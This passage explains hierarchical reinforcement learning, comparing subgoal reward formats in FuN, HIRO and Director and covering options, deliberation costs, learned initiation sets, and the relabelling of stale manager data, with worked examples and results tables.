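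The distance covers the ant's pose as well as its position. If the ant is 3 units from the target position and each of its eight joint angles is off by 0.5, the distance is √(9 + 8 × 0.25), or about 3.3. Correcting the position would improve the reward by 1.9, but correcting the whole pose would improve it by only 0.3. The worker therefore has little incentive to match the target pose until the ant is close to the target position.

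### The same walk under both rewards

In this example, the manager wants the ant to go from (0, 0) to (6, 0). The ant covers two units per step, which is unrealistically fast but keeps the numbers small. It walks through the target in one case and stops there in the other. The calculation of FuN's reward assumes that the latent state is the ant's position, the manager keeps pointing east, and c is 3. For the first two steps, the reward is averaged over the history so far, and a displacement of zero counts as a cosine of 0.

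| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Walks on:** x position | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | |
| Distance reward (HIRO) | −4 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −12 |
| Cosine reward (FuN) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Stops:** x position | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | |
| Distance reward (HIRO) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Cosine reward (FuN) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4 |

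The ant that stops gets a higher distance reward but a lower cosine reward than the ant that keeps going. FuN's cosine reward has no target state for the worker to reach, and at step 6 it would fall to 0 for the stationary ant.

FuN's manager can't easily make up for this, because every direction has length 1 and none of them means "stay". If it alternated between east and west until the recent directions cancelled out, w would be zero, every action would get the same score, and the worker would choose its actions at random rather than stand still. This may not matter much in a game where the agent should nearly always be moving, but it matters a good deal when sending a robot to a particular spot.

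### HIRO's comparison with FuN

Nachum and colleagues compared the two designs on four tasks with the simulated ant. In Ant Gather, the ant collects apples and avoids bombs, and its score is the number of apples minus bombs. Ant Maze is the ⊃-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, the ant has to go around a movable block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead jams the block in the ant's way. In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. The last three columns give the share of episodes in which the ant ended within 5 units of the target.

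| | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
| HIRO with FuN's learned representation | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| HIRO with FuN's transition policy gradient | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.56 ± 0.39 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| HIRO with FuN's cosine reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.22 |
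| All three changes together | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Each entry is the performance of the best policy found in 10 million training steps, averaged over ten runs. The caption labels the second number a standard error, but ten success rates between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above about 0.17, so 0.39 and 0.33 are more likely standard deviations. In that case, the cosine reward's average of 0.16 in the maze probably comes from a few runs that partly worked and a majority that failed.

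These large differences favour HIRO's format for this kind of task, but they are weak evidence about FuN itself. No official code for FuN was available, so Nachum and colleagues built its ideas into their own system. Their version of the transition policy gradient modifies HIRO's off-policy correction, the step that relabels the manager's old data. They also left out FuN's dilated memory, reasoning that the ant tasks are low-dimensional and fully observable. In this memory, ten groups of cells take turns to update so that each retains information for longer. Leaving it out is reasonable for these tasks, but FuN failed catastrophically when Vezhnevets and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary recurrent memory. The table therefore tests three of FuN's ideas, outside their original setting and on tasks where useful coordinates were available from the start.

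This table, too, reports task scores. The cosine reward's failure is equally consistent with a worker that runs past its subgoals and one that never learned to walk properly. Reach rates or final distances to the subgoals would have distinguished the two.

### Director's subgoals are imagined states

Four years after HIRO, Hafner and colleagues returned to learned representations with a system called Director. Its *world model* is a network that compresses the agent's observations into a vector of 1,024 numbers and predicts how that vector will change. Each subgoal is one of these vectors, so it describes a complete situation as the world model represents it. The world model, the manager and the worker all train at the same time.

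Choosing 1,024 numbers directly would be hard for the manager. A second network therefore learns to compress each vector into eight symbols, each with eight possible values, which allows about 17 million combinations. The manager picks a combination, a decoder expands it into a full vector g, and the worker pursues g for 8 steps. Its reward is

$$r_t = \Big(\frac{g}{m}\Big)^{\!\top} \Big(\frac{s_{t+1}}{m}\Big), \qquad m = \max(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s_{t+1} \rVert)$$

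Director's reward resembles a cosine, but it gives the worker a reason to stop at the subgoal. FuN compares the direction of a movement with the command, while Director compares the state itself with the subgoal. Suppose the subgoal vector has length 10 and the state points in exactly the same direction. The reward is 1 if the state also has length 10, but 0.5 if its length is 5 or 20. An ordinary cosine would be 1 in all three cases. Hafner and colleagues changed the cosine because a worker could otherwise stay near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny movement is enough to point the state in any direction.

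Hafner and colleagues also report that cosine similarity worked better than straight-line distance in their latent space, the opposite of what Nachum and colleagues found with raw positions. The two results don't really conflict, because the cosines measure different things. Hafner and colleagues say the best choice depends on the feature space, which is hard to reason about. In a learned space, one unit of distance needn't correspond to a fixed amount of walking.

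Director restores reward hiding by rewarding its worker only for reaching subgoals. Hafner and colleagues tested it on four mazes with an ant that, unlike HIRO's, had a first-person camera instead of coordinates and got a reward only while touching the target. Director learned to reach the target reliably in all four, while Dreamer, the same kind of agent without a hierarchy, managed only the smallest. Director also did well on a wide range of standard benchmarks without giving its worker any task reward. Adding task reward at half the weight of the goal reward closed the remaining gap to Dreamer. Task reward helped the worker in FuN too, but Director's hierarchy works without it. That is better evidence that the worker follows its subgoals, because a worker with no task reward can solve the task only through the subgoals its manager sets.

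Even an excellent worker could have a low reach rate if it had to reach each subgoal before the manager's next decision. According to Hafner and colleagues, the manager often learns to choose the most distant subgoals that the worker can achieve, which may be much more than 8 steps away. The worker can learn to head for these because its value estimate extends past the 8 steps, as though the subgoal would stay the same. But the manager may replace the subgoal long before the worker reaches it.

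Director also lets people look at the subgoals. The world model can turn any latent vector back into an image, which shows roughly what the camera would see if the worker reached the subgoal. In one maze, the subgoals showed a purple wall in the middle, then the target, and then the brown wall behind the target, which brought the ant onto the target. In *Crafter*, a survival game, the subgoals showed wood and tools in the inventory display at the bottom of the screen. An observer can compare these images with what the agent then does, but the images can omit part of a subgoal. When the manager directs a walking robot, the image shows a forward-leaning pose, and Hafner and colleagues think the vector probably also specifies a high speed, which a still image can't show.

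### Subgoal formats since 2025

FuN and HIRO are now mainly of historical interest as systems, but newer methods still use HIRO's format. Klissarov and colleagues note that later work kept HIRO's distance reward. In *S3* (2026), a method for choosing more stable subgoals, the manager still outputs a relative change of state for the worker to achieve within c steps.

Other methods still base the reward on distance but measure it in a learned space. In *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026), the subgoal is a point in such a space, and the worker's reward is its negative distance from that point. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) builds the space from a graph of states, so two places on either side of a wall can be far apart in the space even if they are close on the floor. This addresses a fault in HIRO,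 which rewards the worker most for being right against the wall when the subgoal is behind it.

Later work also builds on Director's format. *MRS* (2025) keeps its latent subgoals but changes how the manager learns, and *DHP* (2025) still trains its worker on Director's modified cosine. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) encodes a goal image as a latent vector. It then uses a planner, rather than a trained policy, to search for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that vector.

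Some systems now express subgoals in words. *SCOPE* (2025) trains a manager and an "employee" for text environments, and uses a model of the employee to check whether a proposed subgoal is achievable within a set number of steps. *Orbis 2* (2026) describes Hi Robot, in which a vision-language model interprets a complex instruction and picks the next step for a low-level policy to carry out. These systems need some other test of success than a distance in metres or radians, which can't be used to judge whether a robot has followed a verbal instruction.

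With learned subgoal formats, the worker can again only be as accurate as the description of its subgoal, a problem that Nachum and colleagues avoided by using raw states. Like the earlier method HIQL, *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the worker a compressed code for the subgoal, taken from the function that estimates how good a state is for reaching a goal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) tested whether a code learned this way is good enough for the worker. It measured how often the worker reached nearby subgoals taken from optimal trajectories, so the manager's choices did not affect the result. The code from value estimation captured distances in time well, but workers that used it succeeded much less often than workers whose code was designed to preserve the information needed to choose an action.

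## What does fidelity mean when the manager picks an option instead of a state?

Some managers choose from a short list of options instead of describing a target, and the worker runs the chosen option's sub-policy until it stops. The worker can fail to carry out the manager's choice only if the option defines a target, and many options don't.

### What an option consists of

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the options framework in 1999. An option has three parts:

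- an *initiation set*, the states in which the manager may choose it
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a *termination function* β(s), the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state s

In the ⊃-shaped maze, one option could be available anywhere in the bottom corridor, walk the ant east, and stop within one unit of the first corner at (16, 0). Two more options could cover the other two stretches. The manager would then need three decisions to get the ant to the end, whereas HIRO's manager makes 50 in an episode.

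The manager picks an option, waits until it stops, and picks again. Because the wait varies, the manager faces a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which the time between decisions is random. The value of choosing option o in state s is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\big]$$

Here k is the number of steps the option runs, and V is the value of the state in which the manager chooses again. Because of the discount, the manager learns to prefer the faster of two options that end in the same place. The formula depends only on what the option actually does. If the "first corner" option usually leaves the ant halfway there, its Q falls and the manager stops choosing it, even though the calculation doesn't record that the option missed the corner.

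### Options with a target and options without one

A *subgoal option* has a target region, and its policy earns a reward for getting there. It therefore has a reach rate for each starting state:

$$\Pr\big[s_{t+i} \in G_o \text{ for some } i \le H \mid s_t = s,\, o\big]$$

G is the target region and H is the largest number of steps allowed. The size of the region serves as the tolerance and raises the same difficulties.

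An option may run out of time before the worker reaches the subgoal. Some systems also let the manager interrupt an option as soon as another has a higher estimated value. If the manager interrupts an ant halfway along the corridor, the ant has not reached the corner, but we can infer little about the worker from that, so a reach rate should count interruptions separately.

Other options have no target. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained the options' policies, their termination functions and the manager together to increase the task reward. The designer chooses the number of options but specifies no subgoals. When the manager picks option 3, the program runs policy 3, so in a trivial sense the worker always follows the manager's choice. If policy 3 walks the ant into a wall, that lowers the task reward, but the worker hasn't missed a subgoal because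 the manager didn't set one.

Option-critic does not use Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, and Bacon and colleagues regard that as a strength. A subgoal option improves at its own subtask whether or not that helps the whole task, while each update to an option-critic policy takes the whole task into account. But further training may change what an option does, so someone who wants to steer the agent by choosing option 3 has only its past behavior to go by.

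The options sometimes settle into recognisable behaviour. In a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, they were most likely to stop near the doorways, where a person might have put the subgoals. With two options in *Seaquest*, one specialised in going up and the other in going down. An observer could treat the place where each option usually ends as its target and count how often it ends there again. This would be a useful measure of how predictable the option is, but not of how reliably it reaches a target set in advance. Bacon and colleagues show the patterns in pictures and otherwise report task performance.

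Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow and correct an agent whose skills have meanings like "reach the stairs". Subgoal options suit this purpose because each can be named after its target. Options from option-critic are only numbered, so someone has to watch what an option does before naming it, and its behavior may not fit any name.

### Why option-critic's options shrink

When the agent arrives in a new state s′ with option o running, the option continues with probability 1 − β and stops with probability β. The value of arriving there is

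$$U(o,s') = \big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

where V is the average value of letting the manager choose afresh. Raising β slightly changes this value in proportion to V − Q. With A = Q − V, the *advantage* of carrying on, the gradient of the return J with respect to the termination parameters ϑ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',o} \mu(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s',o)$$

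The weight μ reflects how often the agent arrives in s′ with o running, with later arrivals counting less. Training lowers an option's chance of stopping where continuing is worth more than choosing again, and raises it where continuing is worth less. If continuing is worth 0.80 and choosing again is worth 0.75, the advantage is 0.05, so the chance of stopping goes down.

This update is biased towards stopping. If the manager always takes the best option, V equals the highest Q among the options, so the best option has an advantage of zero and every other option has a negative one. In any given state, the update can then raise the chance of stopping or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. If the manager sometimes chooses at random, the best option has a small positive advantage, but errors in the value estimates can easily outweigh it.

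Bacon and colleagues expected options to shrink, because an agent can solve any such problem optimally by choosing single actions, and the return contains no bonus for long options. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained option-critic on Atari games without a countermeasure, and the probability that an option stops at each step soon rose to 100%. Every option then lasts one step, so the manager must choose again at every step. If we knew that the ant was running option 3, we could predict its behavior only for the next tenth of a second.

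### What a deliberation cost restores

Harb and colleagues penalize the agent by a *deliberation cost* η whenever an option stops. They argue that choosing an option takes more computation than following one that is already running. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, the penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is η per step for an option that always stops after one step, but only about 0.11η for one that continues 90% of the time.

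In the termination gradient, the cost appears as a margin:

$$A(s',o) \;\longrightarrow\; A(s',o) + \eta$$

With the deliberation cost, an option keeps running unless choosing again is better by more than η. Bacon and colleagues had already added a margin of 0.01 as a practical fix, and the deliberation cost gives a reason for it. In *Amidar*, a game played on a grid of paths, options trained with the cost ran for long stretches and stopped mainly at intersections, where the agent has a real choice to make.

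The right penalty for stopping an option depends on the scale of the game's rewards, and scores don't vary smoothly with the penalty. When Harb and colleagues counted only the immediate penalty, η = 0.02 raised the score on *Amidar* from 512 to 880 and on *Hero* from 2,625 to 20,100. With η = 0.03, the *Hero* score fell back to 13,490, and the *Breakout* score was 363, compared with 395 with no penalty. In a version that also counted future penalties, η = 0.005 gave a score of zero on *Hero*. Their table has one score for each setting and no measure of spread, so some of this variation may be noise.

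Too large a cost causes the opposite failure. If η exceeds every gap in value between options, A + η is positive everywhere, so training drives the chance of stopping towards zero and whichever option the manager picks first runs for the whole episode. The hierarchy is then a single policy that has to solve the entire task, and the other options go unused. A high return doesn't rule this out either, since a single policy can be optimal.

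Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, measured how long options last under several kinds of cost. One, from 2025, penalises short-lived options and shrinks the longer an option runs. Their method, OC², sets the cost to the gap in value between the running option and its best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. They use a separate objective to fit the cost to this gap. A cost can only reduce the return, so training it to maximise the return would shrink it to zero.

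The table gives their results in the four-rooms grid after 5,000 training episodes, as means and standard deviations over ten runs. The last two columns are counts per episode. They differ because the manager often picks the same option again after it stops.

| Method | Steps to the goal | Steps per option | Option stops | Switches to another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.56 ± 9.06 | 1.46 ± 0.06 | 17.11 ± 7.31 | 7.41 ± 4.51 |
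| Fixed cost, η = 0.005 | 32.99 ± 20.55 | 1.73 ± 0.18 | 18.45 ± 13.26 | 10.30 ± 9.39 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.23 ± 8.55 | 2.33 ± 0.50 | 11.47 ± 3.57 | 5.15 ± 2.49 |
| Duration-based cost | 68.67 ± 36.03 | 27.28 ± 16.65 | 1.55 ± 0.58 | 1.02 ± 0.47 |
| OC² | 19.11 ± 4.89 | 2.99 ± 1.45 | 6.72 ± 1.76 | 4.95 ± 1.64 |

All five methods reached the goal in every evaluation episode, so a 100% success rate is possible with options that last one and a half steps and with options that last 27. The duration-based cost came close to the single-option failure, with about one switch per episode and much longer routes. OC² found the shortest routes on average, but its options lasted only about three steps.

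OC² also adapted faster when the task changed. In Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent nudges a ball past obstacles into a hole, the researchers moved the hole after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, OC² succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based one. Standard deviations across runs were 27 to 38 percentage points, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

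A deliberation cost can therefore make options last longer, and perhaps restore some of the fast adaptation that people want from a hierarchy. It doesn't give an option a target state, so whether the worker did what the manager intended is no easier to check when an option lasts 27 steps than when it lasts one. Ammoura and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the options have specialised in distinct behaviours.

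### Skill chaining gives each option a target

*Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009) used a different method, *skill chaining*, which builds options backwards from the end of the task. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal, which normally works only from nearby states. It then learns which states this option succeeds from, and that region becomes the target of a second option. The second option's starting region becomes the target of a third, and so on back to the start of the task.

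In the ant's maze, the last option might reach (0, 16) reliably only from the top corridor. The option before it would then have to bring the ant into that corridor, and the one before that to a place from which the climb into the corridor succeeds. A target is as large as the region from which the next option works, so nobody has to choose a tolerance by hand.

Each option earns the task reward plus a bonus for reaching its target, so reward hiding is only partial. But in Pinball, the task reward away from the hole is a penalty of 1 or 5 points per step, which mostly encourages speed.

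The initiation set here is a learned prediction of success. Konidaris and Barto trained a classifier for each option, starting from the assumption that the option works everywhere. If an execution reached its target within 250 steps, every state along the way became a positive example. If it failed, only its starting state became a negative example. This asymmetry is reasonable because the later states on a failed path had fewer than 250 steps left and might have led to success with more time. A new option learned from the agent's other experience for ten episodes before the manager could choose it.

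In 100 runs on a Pinball layout, agents with skill chaining were clearly ahead of agents without options by episode 50 and found consistently good solutions by episode 250. Agents that received finished options from earlier runs did well from the first episode, which suggests that the options themselves caused the improvement. In some places the manager learned to bypass an option and choose single actions, sometimes because the option's policy was poor. The results include returns, drawings of the initiation sets and a few sample paths, but not the share of option executions that reached their targets.

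Even that share wouldn't show whether the whole chain succeeds. Three options that each succeed 90% of the time, independently, complete the sequence about 73% of the time. Each option's reach rate is also only as meaningful as the prediction that defines its target. If the last option's classifier accepts too many states, the previous option can bring the ant to a spot inside its target region, and so count as a success, even though the last option fails from that spot.

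*Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) extended the method to states with many more dimensions by using deep neural networks, but the method still depended on accurate initiation sets.

### How a prediction of success goes stale

Only some learned initiation sets predict success. *Options of Interest* (2020) replaces the set with an *interest function*, which makes the manager more or less likely to pick an option in a given state. Training raises the interest in options that end in states with good value for the task, so high interest means the option looks useful from the current state. *LISPR* (2020), a method for reusing policies, instead learns success predictors and derives its initiation sets from them.

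A success predictor is simple to train if the option's policy is fixed. You run the option from many states, record what happens, and fit a classifier. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) describes how these records become outdated when the policy is still learning. Suppose the ant tries the "first corner" option from (4, 0) early in training and falls over, so (4, 0) is labeled a failure. A thousand episodes later the ant can walk, but the old label still counts against that state. Throwing away old examples would waste data, and it isn't clear which ones are too old to keep.

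The error also sustains itself, because the manager can't choose the option at (4, 0) once the classifier excludes that state. The option then gets little practice from there, and the error isn't corrected. Initiation sets therefore tend to shrink and seldom grow back, and the manager may stop using options that would have worked.

Bagaria and colleagues replace the stored success-or-failure labels with an *initiation value function*, a running estimate of the probability that the current policy will reach the target from a given state. After each step, training moves the estimate for a state towards 1 if the next state is in the target region, and otherwise towards the estimate for the next state. Older data remain useful because the method estimates what the current policy would do in the recorded states. A failed attempt can also raise an estimate if it passed through states from which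 the option usually succeeds.

The option's ordinary value function wouldn't work as well, because it predicts reward. A value of −12 could mean that the option reliably takes about twelve steps, or that it finishes quickly half the time and fails the other half. SayCan, which matches a language model's plans to robot skills, avoids this ambiguity by choosing the skills' rewards so that their values can be read as probabilities of success. Its skills are also trained in advance, so their success rates don't shift while the system learns.

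A second version keeps the classifier but changes how much each old example counts. If 𝒱(s) is the estimated probability of success, the weight is

$$w(s) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{V}(s) & \text{if the recorded attempt succeeded} \\ 1 - \mathcal{V}(s) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

When the estimate at (4, 0) rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the weight of the ant's early fall drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Bagaria and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps every success at full weight, reasoning that policies usually improve.

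To stop the sets from shrinking, they admit some states where success is still unlikely:

$$I_o = \{\, s : \mathcal{V}(s) + B(s) > T \,\}$$

T is a threshold, and B is a bonus for states where practice might help. The bonus is either the recent change in 𝒱 or a quantity that falls as the option accumulates attempts from that state. With a threshold of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.3, a state with a 30% chance of success gets in. This lowers the reach rate during training on purpose. Without the bonus, the manager would call options only where they already work, and a high reach rate could hide an option that is useless in most of the maze. (Limits on which states a manager may request raise the same problem.)

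Bagaria and colleagues tested the predictions directly in a four-rooms grid and on the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*. In every episode they reset the simulator to each state in the grid or, in the game, to each of 100 scattered states. They report that their method learned initiation sets faster and more accurately than existing methods. It also identified promising grasps for a simulated robot arm. When they added it to an existing option-discovery method, the agent solved a maze that the baseline agents could not.

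Of the option experiments described here, the accuracy test comes closest to measuring fidelity, because it concerns whether an option will reach its target from a given place. But it scores predictions of success rather than how often the worker succeeds. If an option almost never reached its target, a set that correctly marked nearly the whole maze as places where the option will fail would still be very accurate.

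## Why does a changing worker mislead its manager, and what does relabelling repair?

An option's early failures can count against it long after its policy has improved. A manager that sets subgoals has the same problem with every record in its replay buffer, because the reward and final state in each record depended on how the worker behaved at the time, and training has since changed the worker.

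For example, a worker might start at 0 on a line and receive the subgoal +4 from its manager, which makes its next decision two steps later. Early in training the worker moves one unit per step and ends at 2, so the buffer stores "+4 led to 2". Later the worker learns to cover half the remaining distance at every step, so the same subgoal would now take it to 2 and then to 3. The stored result is out of date, and a manager that trains on it will underestimate how far +4 moves the worker.

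### The worker is part of the manager's environment

For the manager, the worker's movements are part of how the environment responds to a subgoal. *S3* writes the probability of landing in a given state as a function of the current worker. With the subgoal updated at each step, as in HIRO, it is

$$P_\pi(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t)=\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{k=0}^{c-1}\pi(a_{t+k}\mid s_{t+k},g_{t+k})\;p(s_{t+k+1}\mid s_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

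The sum covers every sequence of actions and intermediate states that ends in the given state. The factor p is the environment's response to a single action, which for the ant is the simulator's physics and never changes. The factor π is the worker. Every training update changes π and therefore the whole product. Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes, and the manager's old records violate this assumption, which is called the non-stationarity problem.

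An on-policy manager discards its data before they get very old. HIRO keeps a buffer of 200,000 records at each level. The manager adds only one record every ten steps, so its buffer can cover the last two million steps, ten times as many as the worker's. HIRO updates its worker once per step, so the worker may have been updated two million times since the manager's oldest record was collected.

*SHIRO* (Watanabe, Strong and Eldar, 2022) shows that if an update changes the worker's action probabilities by at most ε in every state, the manager's transition probabilities change by at most 2εc. With c = 10 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.2. The paper argues that the manager can therefore treat the worker as part of a stable environment, provided that consecutive versions of the worker are close. This is reasonable for fresh data but weaker for old data, because small changes add up over many updates.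 With c = 10, the limit reaches 1 at ε = 0.05 and no longer constrains the probabilities. SHIRO still uses HIRO's relabelling.

As the manager learns, it also causes a milder problem for the worker by setting new subgoals that the worker has seldom practised reaching. But the worker's old records stay accurate, because neither the physics nor the formula for the intrinsic reward changes.

### How HIRO rewrites the subgoal

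HIRO keeps the manager's old records and changes the subgoal stored in them. Nachum and colleagues ask which subgoal would have made the current worker take the actions that the old worker took. To answer this, the buffer has to keep all ten intermediate states and actions for each of the manager's decisions. Before the manager trains on a record, the program goes through three steps:

1. It assembles ten candidate subgoals. One is the original, and one is the change of state that actually happened. The other eight are random draws from a bell curve centred on that change, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the manager's range (about 5 units for the ant's position).
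2. For each candidate, it feeds the recorded states to the current worker, one by one, and compares the worker's outputs with the recorded actions. HIRO's usual rule keeps the candidate's target in place as the recorded position changes.
3. It stores the candidate with the smallest total squared error as the new subgoal, and leaves the states and rewards alone.

The second step amounts to a likelihood calculation. The worker adds Gaussian noise to its output in order to explore, so apart from constants, the log-probability of the recorded actions under candidate g̃ is

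$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i-\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2$$

where μ is the current worker's output without noise.

In the example on the line, the recorded states are 0, 1 and 2 and the recorded actions are 1 and 1. The current worker moves half the remaining distance. Three of the candidates might be these:

| Candidate | Action at 0 | Action at 1 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
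| +4 (original) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| +2 (change achieved) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| +2.5 (random draw) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

The program picks +2.5, which gives the smallest possible error. The record now reads "+2.5 led to 2". If the manager set +2.5, the current worker would go to 1.25 and then to 1.875, so the new record is nearly right. The old record had the worker ending at 2, but the current worker would reach 3 with the old subgoal.

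The new subgoal is +2.5 rather than +2 because this worker stops short. In two steps it covers three quarters of the distance to any subgoal, so the manager has to set a subgoal beyond +2 for the worker to reach +2. Relabelling puts that shortfall into the manager's data, so the manager can learn to compensate for it.

Relabelling does not reduce the worker's shortfall. It changes the manager's records and leaves the worker's parameters alone, so the worker still ends at 3 when the manager sends it to 4. If a person replaced the manager and typed in a target position, the worker would still get only three quarters of the way there. Subgoal fidelity can improve only through the worker's own training on its intrinsic reward. Relabelling can help that training only indirectly, if a better manager sends the worker to places where it gets useful practice.

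The correction is also approximate. An ant's subgoal contains more than ten numbers, so eight random draws sample little of the space. Sometimes there may be no good candidate. If the ant spent ten steps thrashing on its back early in training, perhaps no subgoal would make a competent worker thrash in the same way. The program would still store the best of the ten candidates, and the manager would learn that this subgoal leaves the ant on its back.

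### What happens without the correction

Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO without relabelling, so the manager learned from its old records unchanged. They report that this version can do quite well. Relabelling gave a significant benefit on the two harder tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall, where the ant has to move a block. Their evidence is learning curves averaged over ten runs, and the text gives no final figures.

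In another variant, Nachum and colleagues removed the non-stationarity by training the worker alone for two million steps on random subgoals, then freezing it before training the manager. This variant did best only on Ant Gather, where the ant collects apples in open space, and did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks. Since a frozen worker never makes the manager's records false, this suggests that stale data was not the main obstacle on those tasks. Nachum and colleagues explain that the harder tasks need different kinds of movement at different stages. A worker that keeps learning can adapt when the ant arrives somewhere new, such as beside a block, whereas a frozen worker has only the movements it learned from random subgoals.

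They conclude from the Ant Gather result that their correction is still imperfect, because a system with a frozen worker, which needs no correction, did better. That is probably right, but they also mention that the frozen worker no longer added exploration noise to its actions. Freezing the worker therefore made the manager's outcomes both stationary and less random, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

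They also tried other corrections, and in preliminary tests none worked as well as the one they kept. The textbook method is *importance weighting*, which leaves the subgoal alone and multiplies the manager's training target by

$$w=\prod_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\frac{\mu_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i,g_i)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i,g_i)}$$

One correction gives more weight to records of behaviour that the new worker is more likely to produce than the old one was. This is correct on average, but each weight is the product of ten ratios, one for each action, so it is very unstable. If the new worker is twice as likely as the old one to take each action, the weight is 1,024, and if it is half as likely, the weight is about 0.001. Nachum and colleagues found that the variance was too high for the method to work in practice.

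A compromise was to look for a subgoal that brings this weight close to 1, meaning that the new worker is about as likely to produce the actions as the old one was. Such a subgoal may not exist, so the result is still biased. The remaining approach was to predict outcomes. A model of where the current worker goes could supply a new final state for the old subgoal, or a new subgoal for the old final state. Learning such a model is often about as hard as building a fully model-based system, so they tried a shortcut and assumed that the worker gets roughly where the manager sends it. This replaces the correction with an assumption of obedience. (HAC makes a similar move when it replaces the manager's subgoal with the state the worker reached.)

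### Relabelling with a learned model

HIRO's correction tests the current worker in states that the old worker visited. On the line, the current worker with subgoal +2.5 would move to 1.25 first, but HIRO scores its second action from the recorded position, 1. Over ten steps, the current worker could drift far from the recorded path, and its behaviour on that path would then be a poor guide to what it would do.

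*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a system called GCMR. It trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses them to simulate where the current worker would go under each candidate subgoal. It then compares the simulated actions with the recorded ones. If the simulation were perfect and HIRO's other rules stayed the same, the best subgoal on the line would be +2.4 instead of +2.5.

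Predictions from a learned model get worse as they build on each other, so GCMR blends each predicted state with the recorded one:

$$\hat s_{i+1}=(1-\rho^{\,i-t})\,\hat f(\hat s_i,\hat a_i)+\rho^{\,i-t}\,s_{i+1},\qquad \rho=0.95$$

where f̂ is one of the prediction networks, picked at random. The first predicted state gets no weight at all. With a decision interval of ten steps, the state used to score the tenth action is still about two-thirds recorded. GCMR is therefore a modest adjustment to HIRO's correction, and in the two-step example it would choose the same +2.5.

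Wang and colleagues also show that relabelling has a side effect. They plotted the subgoals in the buffer of an ant in a large maze before and after the correction, and many of the new ones lay outside the range that the manager had been setting. They link this to unstable training. Their remedy, *soft relabelling*, moves the stored subgoal a set distance towards the new one instead of replacing it. This distance needs tuning, because performance suffered both when it was too small for the correction to have much effect and when it was so large that the unfamiliar subgoals returned.

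Wang and colleagues report that GCMR as a whole outperformed several earlier methods, but this result doesn't separately test the correction or the worker's obedience. GCMR also trains the worker to prefer next states that have high values under the manager's value function. This relaxes reward hiding, as FuN did, so a higher score could come from a worker that follows its subgoals less closely.

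### The subgoal that loses its training target

Liu and Jing raise a different objection in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (October 2026). On the line, the manager originally chose +4. After relabelling, it learns the value of +2.5 from the record, and nothing in the record directly updates its estimate for +4. But the manager may still choose +4, so it needs to learn what that subgoal is worth now that the worker gets to 3.

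In 16 agents trained with relabelling, Liu and Jing found that only 27.9% of the relabelled training inputs kept the original subgoal. The test was strict, since it counted a subgoal as changed if it moved by more than a millionth. A neural network also generalises between similar subgoals, so an update for a subgoal of +3.9 would normally shift the estimate for +4 as well. Liu and Jing acknowledge this indirect effect. Their objection matters most when relabelling moves the subgoal a long way, and the percentage doesn't show how far subgoals moved.

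Their method, HTB, starts from the factor p in the manager's transition probability. The outcome of a given action doesn't depend on the worker, although the outcome of ten steps under a subgoal does. If the manager's value function takes the worker's action as an input, a single recorded step remains valid evidence whichever worker produced it and whichever subgoal was set at the time.

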